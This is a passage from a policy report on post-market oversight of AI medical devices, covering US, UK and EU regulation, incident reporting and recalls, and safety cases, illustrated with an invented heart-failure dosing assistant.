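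A pilot called TEMPO already exempts some digital health products from authorisation before sale while companies collect real-world data, MedTech Dive reported. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The pilot could show whether companies collect useful evidence once patients are using their products.

### How manufacturers, hospitals and patients responded

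In September 2025, before the discussion paper, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to Mondaq, the FDA's questions covered data quality, human oversight, and how to detect and respond to changes in performance.

MedTech Dive reported that device companies and their lobbying groups opposed monitoring requirements for every product and wanted the FDA to use existing quality measures and a risk-based approach. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the industry group AdvaMed had already argued that the agency's powers before and after sale were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways.

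The industry's case is reasonable for a fixed device with a narrow use, where a universal rule could create a lot of paperwork and uncover few problems. It is weaker for a device built on a model that another company can change. A quality system triggered only by a design change or a complaint may miss a gradual decline, and Owens and colleagues found that hospitals had discovered most failures by chance.

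The American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations, took a middle position in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). It wanted risk-based standards for evaluating devices after deployment, and wanted them to apply to vendors and developers. It also asked the FDA to help overcome the lack of incentives and infrastructure for this work. 24x7 Magazine reported that the AHA suggested a detailed monitoring plan could streamline clearance. The FDA raised a similar exchange the following year.

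The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals. Patients, healthcare providers and device companies all took part, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes as a way to plan risk controls and evidence. But the Chamber, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, opposes using a device's position on the grid to decide its legal class or route to market. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the actual risk. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples.

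The Chamber also disputes two of the FDA's ideas. It objects to treating a function as riskier just because patients use it, since a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment differs greatly from one that recommends an immediate change of drug. It also prefers testing specific tasks to assessing "competency", which might imply a general, human-like ability that the device lacks. The benchmark evidence partly supports this second objection, since models with excellent exam scores did much worse at specific tasks.

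Provider groups mainly argued that technology companies, not doctors, should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, in *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*. The AHA also sent the FDA recommendations in October 2026.

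Manufacturers are well placed to do some of the monitoring because they know when the software changes and can compare results from many hospitals. But they cannot see how long a nurse spends on each approval, or whether a patient was later admitted elsewhere, unless a hospital or insurer tells them. A rule that made manufacturers responsible for monitoring would also have to require hospitals to share information.

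Patient groups have generally asked for more oversight. In the 2025 consultation, patients called for stronger reporting after products are sold. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. In 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen urged the FDA to adopt stricter requirements for generative AI devices.

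Kellie Owens, the ethicist who led the interviews on hospital monitoring, also welcomed the FDA's attention to what happens after sale. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working, but "that's not always happening". She thinks hospitals still have to vet the tools and use them responsibly.

### United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale. They must have a plan for actively collecting information about each device, analyse that information and act on what they find. Makers of higher-risk devices must also produce safety reports every one or two years, depending on the device's class. These continuing duties are more explicit than the duties for most AI devices in the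 US, but the rules don't specify how often a company should test its model or how many outputs a clinician should review.

Great Britain's rules for sorting devices by risk are older than the EU's and put much medical software in the lowest class. Manufacturers can usually certify such products without an outside assessment. The MHRA plans to move some of this software into higher classes.

The agency also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work together on problems that current rules handle badly. It aims to find out which evidence and safeguards would work before the MHRA writes them into rules. Participation does not authorise a product for sale. The first participants included the multi-site monitoring service FAMOS and a language-model tool that answers questions about clinical guidelines. A second group of seven technologies, announced in October 2025,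 included software that writes consultation notes.

In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. Its questions include how to oversee systems after deployment and how to divide responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare organisations and clinicians.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which technologies to use, can recommend a product while hospitals collect more evidence. In January 2025 it did so for four AI tools that help staff find fractures on X-rays. NICE then reviews its recommendation using that evidence. This resembles the trade the FDA is considering, except that these products must already meet the requirements for sale as medical devices.

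Some software that falls outside UK device law must still meet safety standards. In England, suppliers of health IT systems must identify hazards and document how they control them, and organisations that use the systems must do the same. Both must have a qualified clinician oversee the work.

### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class. Private organisations called notified bodies assess these products before sale. Software whose errors could seriously worsen a patient's health goes into a higher class, and software whose errors could cause death or irreversible damage goes into the highest. The heart-failure assistant would probably fall into one of these two classes.

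The regulation also requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence after a device is sold. They must keep a surveillance plan, regularly update their clinical evaluation, and either follow up the device's use in patients or justify not doing so. Manufacturers of devices in the two highest risk classes must also write a safety report every year. A notified body must approve significant changes to the device, which can slow frequent updates.

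The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes medical AI as high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body, and adds duties for providers and hospitals. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep logs and monitor performance after sale. Hospitals must follow the system's instructions for use and assign trained people to oversee it. The act also requires providers to design for effective human oversight and mentions automation bias, a danger that a test of the model alone would miss. However, warning users about this bias may do little to prevent it.

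The AI Act also allows for planned updates to systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider specified in advance and that the original assessment covered do not require a new assessment under the act. This resembles a predetermined change control plan, but the manufacturer must also meet the Medical Device Regulation's separate rules on changes.

The act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. A month later it went further, proposing that these duties no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission could instead add AI requirements through the device rules. Manufacturers had complained of having to satisfy two overlapping laws. Removing the overlap would reduce duplicated work, but patients' protection would then depend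 on which duties the Commission carried over, and when. Both proposals needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

### The three systems compared

| | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-term evidence** | Complaint handling and reports of serious harm; the FDA can order further studies of some devices | Surveillance plan for every device; regular safety reports for higher-risk ones | Surveillance plan, updated clinical evaluation and regular safety reports; the AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems |
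| **Updates** | New application for significant changes, unless an agreed change control plan covers them | Manufacturer manages changes; outside assessment of significant changes to higher-risk devices | Notified body approves significant changes; the AI Act makes room for changes specified in advance |
| **Systems outside device law** | Little FDA oversight of excluded decision support, wellness tools and general chatbots | Safety standards for health IT in England, but no device assessment | AI Act duties for some systems, such as telling people when they are talking to an AI |
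| **Changes under discussion** | More monitoring after sale, possibly in return for less certainty before it | New framework informed by the National Commission and AI Airlock | Later start for AI Act duties on devices, or moving those duties into device law |

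## How are failures reported, investigated and corrected?

Manufacturers and regulators learn about many failures only when someone reports them. An incident report describes one event in which a product harmed a patient or could have. It can help explain how a single output led to harm, which complements routine monitoring that can reveal a change across thousands of outputs.

### From the bedside to a correction

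In a hypothetical case, an update to the heart-failure assistant removes the dates from blood test results. The assistant treats a six-week-old kidney test as new and suggests raising a patient's diuretic dose by one step. A nurse approves the change. Nine days later, the patient arrives at another hospital's emergency department, severely dehydrated and with a kidney injury.

The emergency doctors may never suspect the software, because diuretics sometimes damage the kidneys under ordinary care, and the patient's medication list shows the dose but not where the suggestion to increase it came from. A pharmacist at the heart-failure clinic might be the first to make the connection, after reading the discharge letter and noticing that nobody had tested the patient's kidneys before the increase.

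*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that US hospitals, importers and manufacturers must report certain events involving medical devices. The hospital must tell the manufacturer about a serious injury. The manufacturer must then tell the FDA, normally within 30 days, or within five working days if it has to act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would probably cause death or serious injury. Nurses and patients can choose to report to the FDA themselves.

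To find the cause, an investigator would need a record like this:

| Detail | In this case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Assistant 4.2, with its exact foundation model and prompt | Which other hospitals are at risk |
| Input | A kidney result with no date | The fault began before the model answered |
| Output | "Kidney function normal. Raise dose by one step." | What the nurse saw |
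| Clinician's action | Approved in six seconds without opening the result | Why the check failed |
| Outcome | Kidney injury after nine days | How serious the harm was |
| Total use | 14,000 suggestions from this version, 310 of them based on old results | How many other patients to check |

The assistant should save most of these details with every suggestion, because the company may be unable to recreate the error later. A language model can answer the same question differently, and the supplier may have replaced the model.

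The clinic can switch off the assistant the same day, but only the company can repair it for every customer. Under US law, a recall can mean either correcting a product or removing it, so a software update may count as one. Companies usually start recalls themselves. The FDA can order one if a company fails to act on a danger to health, according to Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. ECRI's *FDA expanded its Early Alert pilot communication program for medical devices* describes an FDA pilot programme for warning the public sooner about potentially high-risk problems. These early alerts are separate from formal recalls.

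Fixing the software would not help patients who are already taking too high a dose. The company would have to tell each hospital which patients had received one of the 310 suggestions, and the hospitals would have to contact those patients.

### Why a database built for hardware misses AI errors

The FDA's public database of device reports is called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a report includes the device's name, its manufacturer, the dates, the type of event and a written account. The reporting system was designed for hardware such as stents and hip implants, and a broken implant is much easier to recognise than a bad prediction from an AI model.

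Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. This could happen with a well-calibrated model, since one in five patients given that prediction should be healthy. Poor calibration shows up only across many patients, so a report about a single patient could not reveal it.

People often check or act on an AI's output before a patient is harmed, which makes the cause harder to classify. In January 2019, a patient received a negative result from a HeartFlow heart test, then developed severe chest pain. A scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software, but MAUDE lists the event as a device injury. The heart-failure company could make the opposite mistake by blaming the nurse for approving the dose and never discovering that its update had removed the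 dates.

A report that gives only a product's name does not identify the version, because the name usually stays the same after an update. Reports also don't include the total number of times people used the product. Babic and colleagues found 275 reports about a blood glucose monitor from DarioHealth and only two about the WAVE Clinical Platform, which hospital staff use to monitor patients remotely. Many of the DarioHealth reports described mistakes by users, such as using an expired test strip. Both WAVE reports described emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people. Without knowing how often people used each product, nobody can tell from these numbers which was safer.

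Products outside device law are usually outside this reporting system too. HIT Consultant reported, for example, that wellness devices that estimate measures such as blood oxygen have no mandatory reporting.

### What the reports and recalls contain

Babic and colleagues analysed MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covered both reports and recalls. Chen and colleagues examined only recalls.

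| Study | AI devices | Reports in MAUDE | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943 | Not studied |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 489, about 36 devices | 113, of 40 devices |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | At least one for 52 devices | 43 devices |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Not studied | 162 |

The samples overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. The figures also depend on how the researchers matched reports to products, because the FDA's databases have no separate code for AI devices.

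Of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues found, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Both deaths were of people who used the DarioHealth monitor, and each report either included a statement that the device was not involved or gave no sign that it was. The DarioHealth monitor and a laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 594 of the reports. Their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting.

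None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no event date, and 30% did not state the reporter's occupation. Across all medical devices, 22% of reports lacked the event date and 13% lacked the reporter's occupation. Manufacturers sometimes tried to find out more but got no reply from the user.

The recall studies mostly describe conventional faults in products that contain AI. Lin and colleagues attributed 85 of 113 recalls (75%) to software problems, including lost scans, flipped images and wrong drug doses. One device was recalled for low sensitivity, which is closer to a failure that a benchmark might detect. Chen and colleagues found that software design was the recorded cause of 68 of 162 recalls (42%), compared with 7% for other devices cleared through the 510(k) process. Manufacturers were still investigating another 37. None of the 42 causes in the FDA's recall records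 is specific to drift or unsuitable training data, so a recall for either would have to appear under a broader heading.

Users' role in these failures is unclear. Chen and colleagues found only two recalls attributed to use error, but Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used a device were the most common type reported, affecting 12 of 43 recalled devices. Chen and colleagues counted the official causes of recalls, which manufacturers largely determine, whereas Ren and colleagues counted every type of problem in reports and safety notices about a device, whether or not it led to the recall. A confusing screen could appear as a use problem in a report and as a software design fault in the recall record.

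Half of the recalls in Ren and colleagues' sample came within 458 days of authorisation. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices whose public documents stated that there had been no clinical performance study, and 2.6% of devices with such a study. After adjustment for other differences, the estimated gap was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices, perhaps because the combined devices have more parts that can fail.

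Recalls also reveal faults that incident reports miss. In Ren and colleagues' study, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had neither a matching MAUDE report nor a matching safety notice on the websites of regulators in 18 European countries. Lin and colleagues found no reported adverse event for 26 of their 40 recalled devices. Some of these devices may have had no reports because the manufacturer found the fault before it harmed anyone, which is how a good system should work.

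### ECRI's reporting network and FDA contract

ECRI (2026), a US patient-safety nonprofit, announced on 25 August 2026 that it was extending its Problem Reporting Network to AI errors. The network has offered free, confidential reporting of device problems since 1972. Clinicians and hospitals can now report a suspected AI error even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. The network accepts reports about AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices, so it can cover products that the FDA does not regulate.

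ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. ECRI cannot order a recall, but if its experts identify a safety risk, it issues a hazard report with advice on how to reduce the risk, and informs manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

ECRI published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small and did not measure how often respondents used AI, so it cannot be used to estimate an error rate. The large share who were unsure suggests that many errors would never be reported.

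ECRI will also study AI devices for the FDA. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the contract on 18 November, and ECRI (2026) formally announced it on 3 December. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, gives the main terms:

- **Participants:** US hospitals will join a Clinical AI Advisory Group. Recruitment runs until March 2027.
- **Data:** ECRI will analyse 12 months of data on how devices perform after hospitals start using them. The aim is to detect drift and faults in how devices connect with other hospital systems before they harm patients.
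- **Publication:** ECRI will produce public interactive dashboards and independent evaluation reports.

Yesil describes a nationwide, real-time surveillance system. Schabacker described a more modest plan to develop a way to evaluate devices with hospitals' help, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Recruitment will continue into 2027, so the dashboards are unlikely to help hospitals soon.

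The project could supply data that MAUDE lacks if hospitals record each device's version and total use. But hospitals that volunteer may be better than average at managing AI, so their results could make devices look safer than they are elsewhere. A year is also too short to detect some harms, such as the interval cancers that MASAI counted over two years.

### What discourages people from reporting

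Device events can go unreported because staff do not realise that a device contributed, do not know how to report the event, or work where reporting is unusual (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024, *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*). AI makes the first problem worse, because staff may see no sign of a fault when a suggestion is wrong but plausible.

Reporting also takes time. If the heart-failure nurse had to look up the assistant's software version, copy its messages and request the blood test log, she might give up. If a button attached these details automatically, she would only have to write what happened.

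Blame and liability are harder to remove. The nurse would be reporting an error that she had approved. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that it is unsettled who is liable when an algorithm that changes over time causes harm. The hospital may worry that a report will become evidence against it, and the company may worry that reporting will look like an admission of fault. Owens and colleagues suggested that some institutions may prefer not to know about harms for which they could be liable. A contract could add to the problem if it treated the assistant's prompts or logs as the company's trade secrets.

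Confidential reporting can reduce some of these fears. US law generally protects reports to federally certified patient safety organisations from use in lawsuits, and ECRI runs one such organisation with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP). The duty to report serious injuries still applies. ISMP has also agreed to share anonymous reports of medication errors with the FDA, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP receives FDA contract to help curb medication errors*. A wrong diuretic dose is a medication error whether or not an AI suggested it, so these reports might reveal AI failures too. However, investigators cannot ask anonymous senders for missing details.

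### Proposed changes

Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to send the FDA an update every three months if a device's training data or conditions of use have changed substantially. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results, and compare performance between groups of patients. These checks would cover problems that no individual report can show. But manufacturers can report only the changes they know about, and three months is a long time to wait if a new version is harming patients.

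They also suggest that someone independent should investigate serious injuries and deaths before a report is filed. That could prevent mistakes such as the two misclassified deaths, but it could also delay a warning. The FDA could instead accept a preliminary report at once and correct it after the investigation.

Other proposals differ on how much data to collect. In its *Washington Download* (2025), AMIA, a US society for health informatics, favours sharing data across institutions to allow combined reporting. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes limiting AI-specific surveillance to devices that are unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm, and leaving the rest to existing safety processes. This would save work, but regulators would have to judge in advance which devices are risky. The heart-failure assistant would clearly qualify, but a tool that only summarises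 notes might not, even though it could be just as dangerous if it left out a drug allergy.

Someone also needs the authority to act on a report, and Schabacker urged hospitals to decide who has it before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management distinguishes between overriding one output, suspending a system across a unit and deciding that it is safe to use again. In the invented case, the nurse could override an output and the lead cardiologist could suspend the assistant. Before restoring it, the clinic should test the repaired version on the case that led to the injury and on other cases with missing or old results.

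### What a low number of reports means

The number of reports depends on much more than safety:

reports = uses × rate of harm × share of harms linked to the product × share of those reported

Two invented products show how misleading the total can be:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Serious harms | 100 | 10 |
| Harms that staff link to the product | 20 | 10 |
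| Reports | 5 | 5 |

Product A causes ten times as much harm as the other product, but each has five reports. A rise in reports is also ambiguous, because it could follow a dangerous update or a campaign, such as ECRI's, that encourages more people to report.

A low number of reports is more reassuring when the harm is obvious, people report it reliably and the product has been used many times. If an AI-controlled pump stopped working, staff would probably notice at once. They would be much less likely to notice that an AI assistant had kept doses slightly too high for a year.

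The heart-failure clinic could estimate how much harm goes unreported. Each year, reviewers could examine a random sample of patients admitted with kidney injury, including those admitted elsewhere if the clinic can get their records, and look for errors by the assistant. If they found ten cases in which the assistant had contributed to the injury, and staff had reported only two, the clinic would know that most of this harm was going unreported.

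## How can the separate pieces of evidence be combined into one judgement of safety?

A hospital deciding whether to use the heart-failure assistant may have results from benchmarks, simulations, a shadow run and a small trial. These results measure different risks in different units, so the hospital cannot simply average them. Safety engineers combine such evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A competing approach assesses the system the way doctors are assessed, through exams, supervised work and regular reviews.

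### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim about one version of a system, used by particular people in a particular place. It lists the hazards, meaning situations that could lead to harm, and explains why the remaining risk from each is acceptable. It also sets conditions under which the claim lapses, such as a software update.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims, arguments and evidence. Evidence is a fact, such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects it to a claim. Suppose the assistant recognised 995 of 1,000 simulated emergencies, and its developer claims that it will recognise emergencies in real patients. The argument has to be that simulated patients describe their symptoms much as real ones do. Writing this argument down lets a reviewer challenge it,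 for example by pointing out that participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment often left out important details.

A safety case has to show that the developer has understood and dealt with all the relevant risks. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts this with the simpler approach of assuming that a product is safe if it meets certain technical standards. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

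### England's two safety standards

England already requires safety cases for health software. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. Both groups must assess the risks, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in this work. A manufacturer can reuse its case for every customer, but each hospital has to write its own because staff, patients and computer systems differ between hospitals.

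NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the standards are legally required. However, NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) explains that health organisations currently have a duty to "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. New laws make it possible to impose a duty to comply, including on IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers.

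The current versions of the standards date from 2018. All 11 focus groups held in 2025 wanted the standards to stay mandatory and identified AI as a gap. In a public consultation that closed on 11 September 2026, NHS England asked, among other things, whether the standards should apply to medical devices, set lighter requirements for low-risk products and allow for software that changes frequently. It plans to publish a summary of the responses and its proposed approach to revising the standards.

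Many organisations do not follow the existing standards. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations. The 178 that gave figures were using 14,747 digital products, counting a product again for each organisation that used it. Among products with information available on safety documents, 17% had both safety case reports, 13% had one and 70% had neither. A missing document does not prove that a product is dangerous, and the figures cover all kinds of digital health technology, not only AI.

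Lack of staff is part of the explanation. The average NHS trust in the study had 107 products and the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026). That would leave less than three working days a year for each product if the officers had no other duties, but most do. Nobody routinely checks whether organisations comply.

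### A worked example: the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, a research system first published in 2018, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis in intensive care. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) used it to show how safety engineering could shape a medical AI system. The paper applied AMLAS, a method that turns the hazards of the whole system into requirements for its machine-learning part.

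The researchers used expert opinion and earlier studies to define four hazards. They then searched 984,269 decision points in past patient records for situations in which each hazard could arise, and counted how often clinicians had made the choice the researchers considered unsafe.

| Hazard | Share of these situations in which clinicians made the unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
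| High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid, but no fluid given | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid, but the maximum fluid dose | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe choices than clinicians for three of the hazards. The difference for the other hazard, listed third in the table, was not significant. The system had learned by earning points when patients survived for 90 days and losing points when they died. Festor and colleagues retrained it with an extra penalty of 30 points for each unsafe choice. Clinicians had made unsafe choices at 2.2% of all decision points, while the original system would have made them at 2.0% and the retrained one at 1.9%.

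The improvement is modest, and the evidence for it has limits. The figures come from the same records the system learned from, and they count the same choices the retraining penalised. Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" choices were probably deliberate. For example, those who left low blood pressure untreated tended to have less severely ill patients. The study also could not show whether patients would have done better with the AI's doses, because no patients received them.

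Festor and colleagues called their approach "necessary but not sufficient" and did not intend the system for real use as it stood. They had not tested it in a hospital, and their list of hazards left out other known ones, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure. The study is therefore an example of one part of a safety case, in which a team names a hazard, measures it, changes the design and measures it again.

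A full safety case has to cover much more than the model's choices. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), also from York, proposes a broader framework that is "balanced, integrated and grounded" and considers the whole system. For the heart-failure assistant, that would include the scale, the blood test connection, the nurse's workload and what patients do with the advice.

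### A short safety case for the heart-failure assistant

Suppose the company has repaired the fault that removed dates from blood tests, and the clinic is considering the new version, 4.3. Its top claim might be:

*Over the next six months, version 4.3 will cause no more serious harm than the clinic's usual care would. This applies to 200 adults with diagnosed heart failure who already take a diuretic and live at home, with a nurse approving every dose change.*

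Three of the hazards are in this table, with invented results.

| Hazard | Why the clinic accepts the risk | Evidence | What would suspend the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dose increase injures the kidneys | A separate program blocks large increases and any increase without a recent blood test; a nurse checks the rest | The program blocked all 300 dangerous suggestions in a test; nurses caught 90% of planted errors | The program lets through a suggestion it should block, or nurses catch fewer than 60% of planted errors in a month |
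| A patient waits at home during an emergency | Fixed rules, separate from the language model, tell patients with danger signs to call an ambulance | The assistant recognised 99.5% of simulated emergencies; 49 of 50 people playing patients understood that they had to call | The assistant tells a patient with danger signs to wait |
| A dose stays slightly too high for months | Patients have monthly blood tests, and a cardiologist reviews each patient's full dose history every three months | Six-month simulations produced no more kidney injuries than the clinic's existing dosing rules | Kidney function declines faster than in similar patients under usual care, or reviews fall a month behind |

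Any serious harm that the assistant might have caused would also suspend it, and so would a new foundation model or prompt. Removing the nurse's approval would require a new case, because the top claim depends on that approval.

The top claim is true only if the clinic has controlled all three hazards, so strong evidence about emergencies cannot make up for weak evidence about slow kidney damage. If the clinic is 95% confident that it has controlled each hazard, it can be only 86% confident that it has controlled all three, assuming the three judgements are independent. Its confidence in the top claim should be lower still, because it may have missed a hazard. For example, a husband might answer the assistant's questions for his wife without knowing that she was breathless in the night.

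The evidence about slow harm is the weakest, since it comes only from simulations. The clinic therefore limits the claim to six months and 200 patients. Even a perfect record within those limits would be far too little evidence to show that serious harm is rare, so the safety case depends mainly on the controls.

A reviewer should also look for reasons the evidence might be misleading. Nurses may find planted errors easier to spot than real ones, so they could be catching far fewer than 90% of real errors. The clinic could reduce this doubt by having a cardiologist re-examine a random sample of the suggestions nurses approved.

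To compare the assistant with usual care, the clinic also needs to know how safe usual care is. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare AI systems with human or automated systems that nobody has formally certified. If the clinic has never counted the kidney injuries under its current dosing rules, it needs to do so before launch.

### Keeping the case current

Traditional safety cases assume that engineers understand a system's design and that it stays the same between approved changes. Lee and colleagues explain that AI systems often break this assumption, partly because outside suppliers can update the underlying model without notice. They propose linking each claim to live measurements, so that new results update the case.

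For each claim, the clinic could record the evidence for it, the software version tested, a measure to watch and a limit for that measure. If the measure crosses its limit, the clinic can no longer rely on that claim or on any claim that depends on it.

Connecting the claims can also reveal problems that separate alarms miss. In the monitoring plan described earlier, the clinic acts if nurses catch fewer than 80% of planted errors, and a cumulative chart tracks the assistant's error rate. At launch, 2% of suggestions are wrong and nurses catch 90% of them, so 20 errors per 10,000 suggestions reach patients. If the error rate rises to 3% and the catch rate falls to 82%, 54 errors per 10,000 suggestions reach patients, almost three times as many. But the catch rate is still above its 80% limit, and the chart might take weeks to detect such a small rise in the error rate. A limit on errors reaching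 patients, calculated from both rates, would alert the clinic sooner.

The same links can save work after an update. If the company replaces the foundation model, it has to repeat the simulations and the tests with people playing patients. It may not have to retest the separate blocking program, as long as the new model does not make new kinds of dangerous suggestion.

Some safety claims have no useful daily measure. Slow kidney damage, for example, takes months to appear, so the part of the safety case that covers it needs an expiry date, after which the clinic must review the evidence or stop using the assistant. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that safety cases report measurements made over time in realistic working conditions.

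Lee and colleagues also suggest having independent bodies check safety cases and keeping a registry of approved versions. They illustrate their approach with a system that evaluates government tenders, so the approach is still unproven in hospitals.

### Treating the system like a doctor

Hospitals rely on exams, supervised training and later reviews rather than writing a safety case for each new doctor, partly because nobody could list every situation a doctor will face. The situations a general-purpose medical AI will face are similarly hard to list, and the FDA's idea of assessing "competency" draws on the same comparison with doctors.

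*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework published in November 2026 mainly by Google staff, develops the parallel in detail. It compares multiple-choice benchmarks to licensing exams, conversations with actors to medical schools' practical exams, and monitoring after launch to US hospitals' reviews of their clinicians. These reviews include a focused review, for instance when a clinician is new to the hospital, and an ongoing review of established staff.

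The framework divides testing into three phases: the foundation model, the finished product and the product in use. Each phase combines benchmarks, automated grading by language models and expert review to assess accuracy, safety and usefulness. An accurate answer can be unsafe, and an accurate and safe one can be useless if the patient cannot understand it. Developers and clinicians would set a pass mark for each product according to its risk, rather than apply a universal one.

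Some of this applies well to the heart-failure assistant. The clinic already knows how to supervise a new nurse closely, allow more independence with experience, and withdraw it after a serious mistake. It could manage the assistant the same way, and patients would probably find this easier to understand than a table of hazards.

But an AI system differs from a doctor in ways that matter for safety. One is that copies of a system share its faults. If a nurse misremembers the maximum dose of a diuretic, the mistake affects only that nurse's patients. If the assistant has the same fault and 100 clinics each use it for 200 patients in one morning, it could give the wrong advice to 20,000 people. Copying also helps, because one repair can reach every clinic, and the clinics can pool their reviews of what is effectively the same practitioner.

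Software can also change far more abruptly than a person. A doctor who worked safely last month will probably work much the same way this month, so a hospital can reasonably wait between reviews. But a supplier could replace the assistant's foundation model overnight, and earlier reviews would then describe a different system. The clinic would need to review each new version as well as holding reviews at regular intervals.

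Exam results are also weaker evidence about an AI system than about a person. Someone who passes a medical licensing exam has usually spent years with patients and can do many simpler things that the exam does not test, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood a question. The experiment by Bean and colleagues suggests that a language model can pass without these abilities.

Expert reviews are not fully reliable for doctors either. According to the Google-led framework, two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more, and such disagreement long predates AI. The framework offers no evidence that its approach makes systems safer, and most of its authors work for a company that sells AI models.

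The comparison with doctors is more useful for planning supervision than for deciding whether the assistant is safe. If the assistant passed an exam and three reviews, the clinic still would not know whether anyone had tested what happens when a blood test result arrives without a date. A safety case could include the same exam and reviews as evidence, but whoever writes it would also have to explain which hazard each one addresses.

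### Do safety cases work?

People who write a safety case usually want to use or sell the system, so they may collect favourable evidence and overlook the rest. Feakins and colleagues discuss this problem for the most capable general-purpose AI models. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects", meaning that it can distort researchers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

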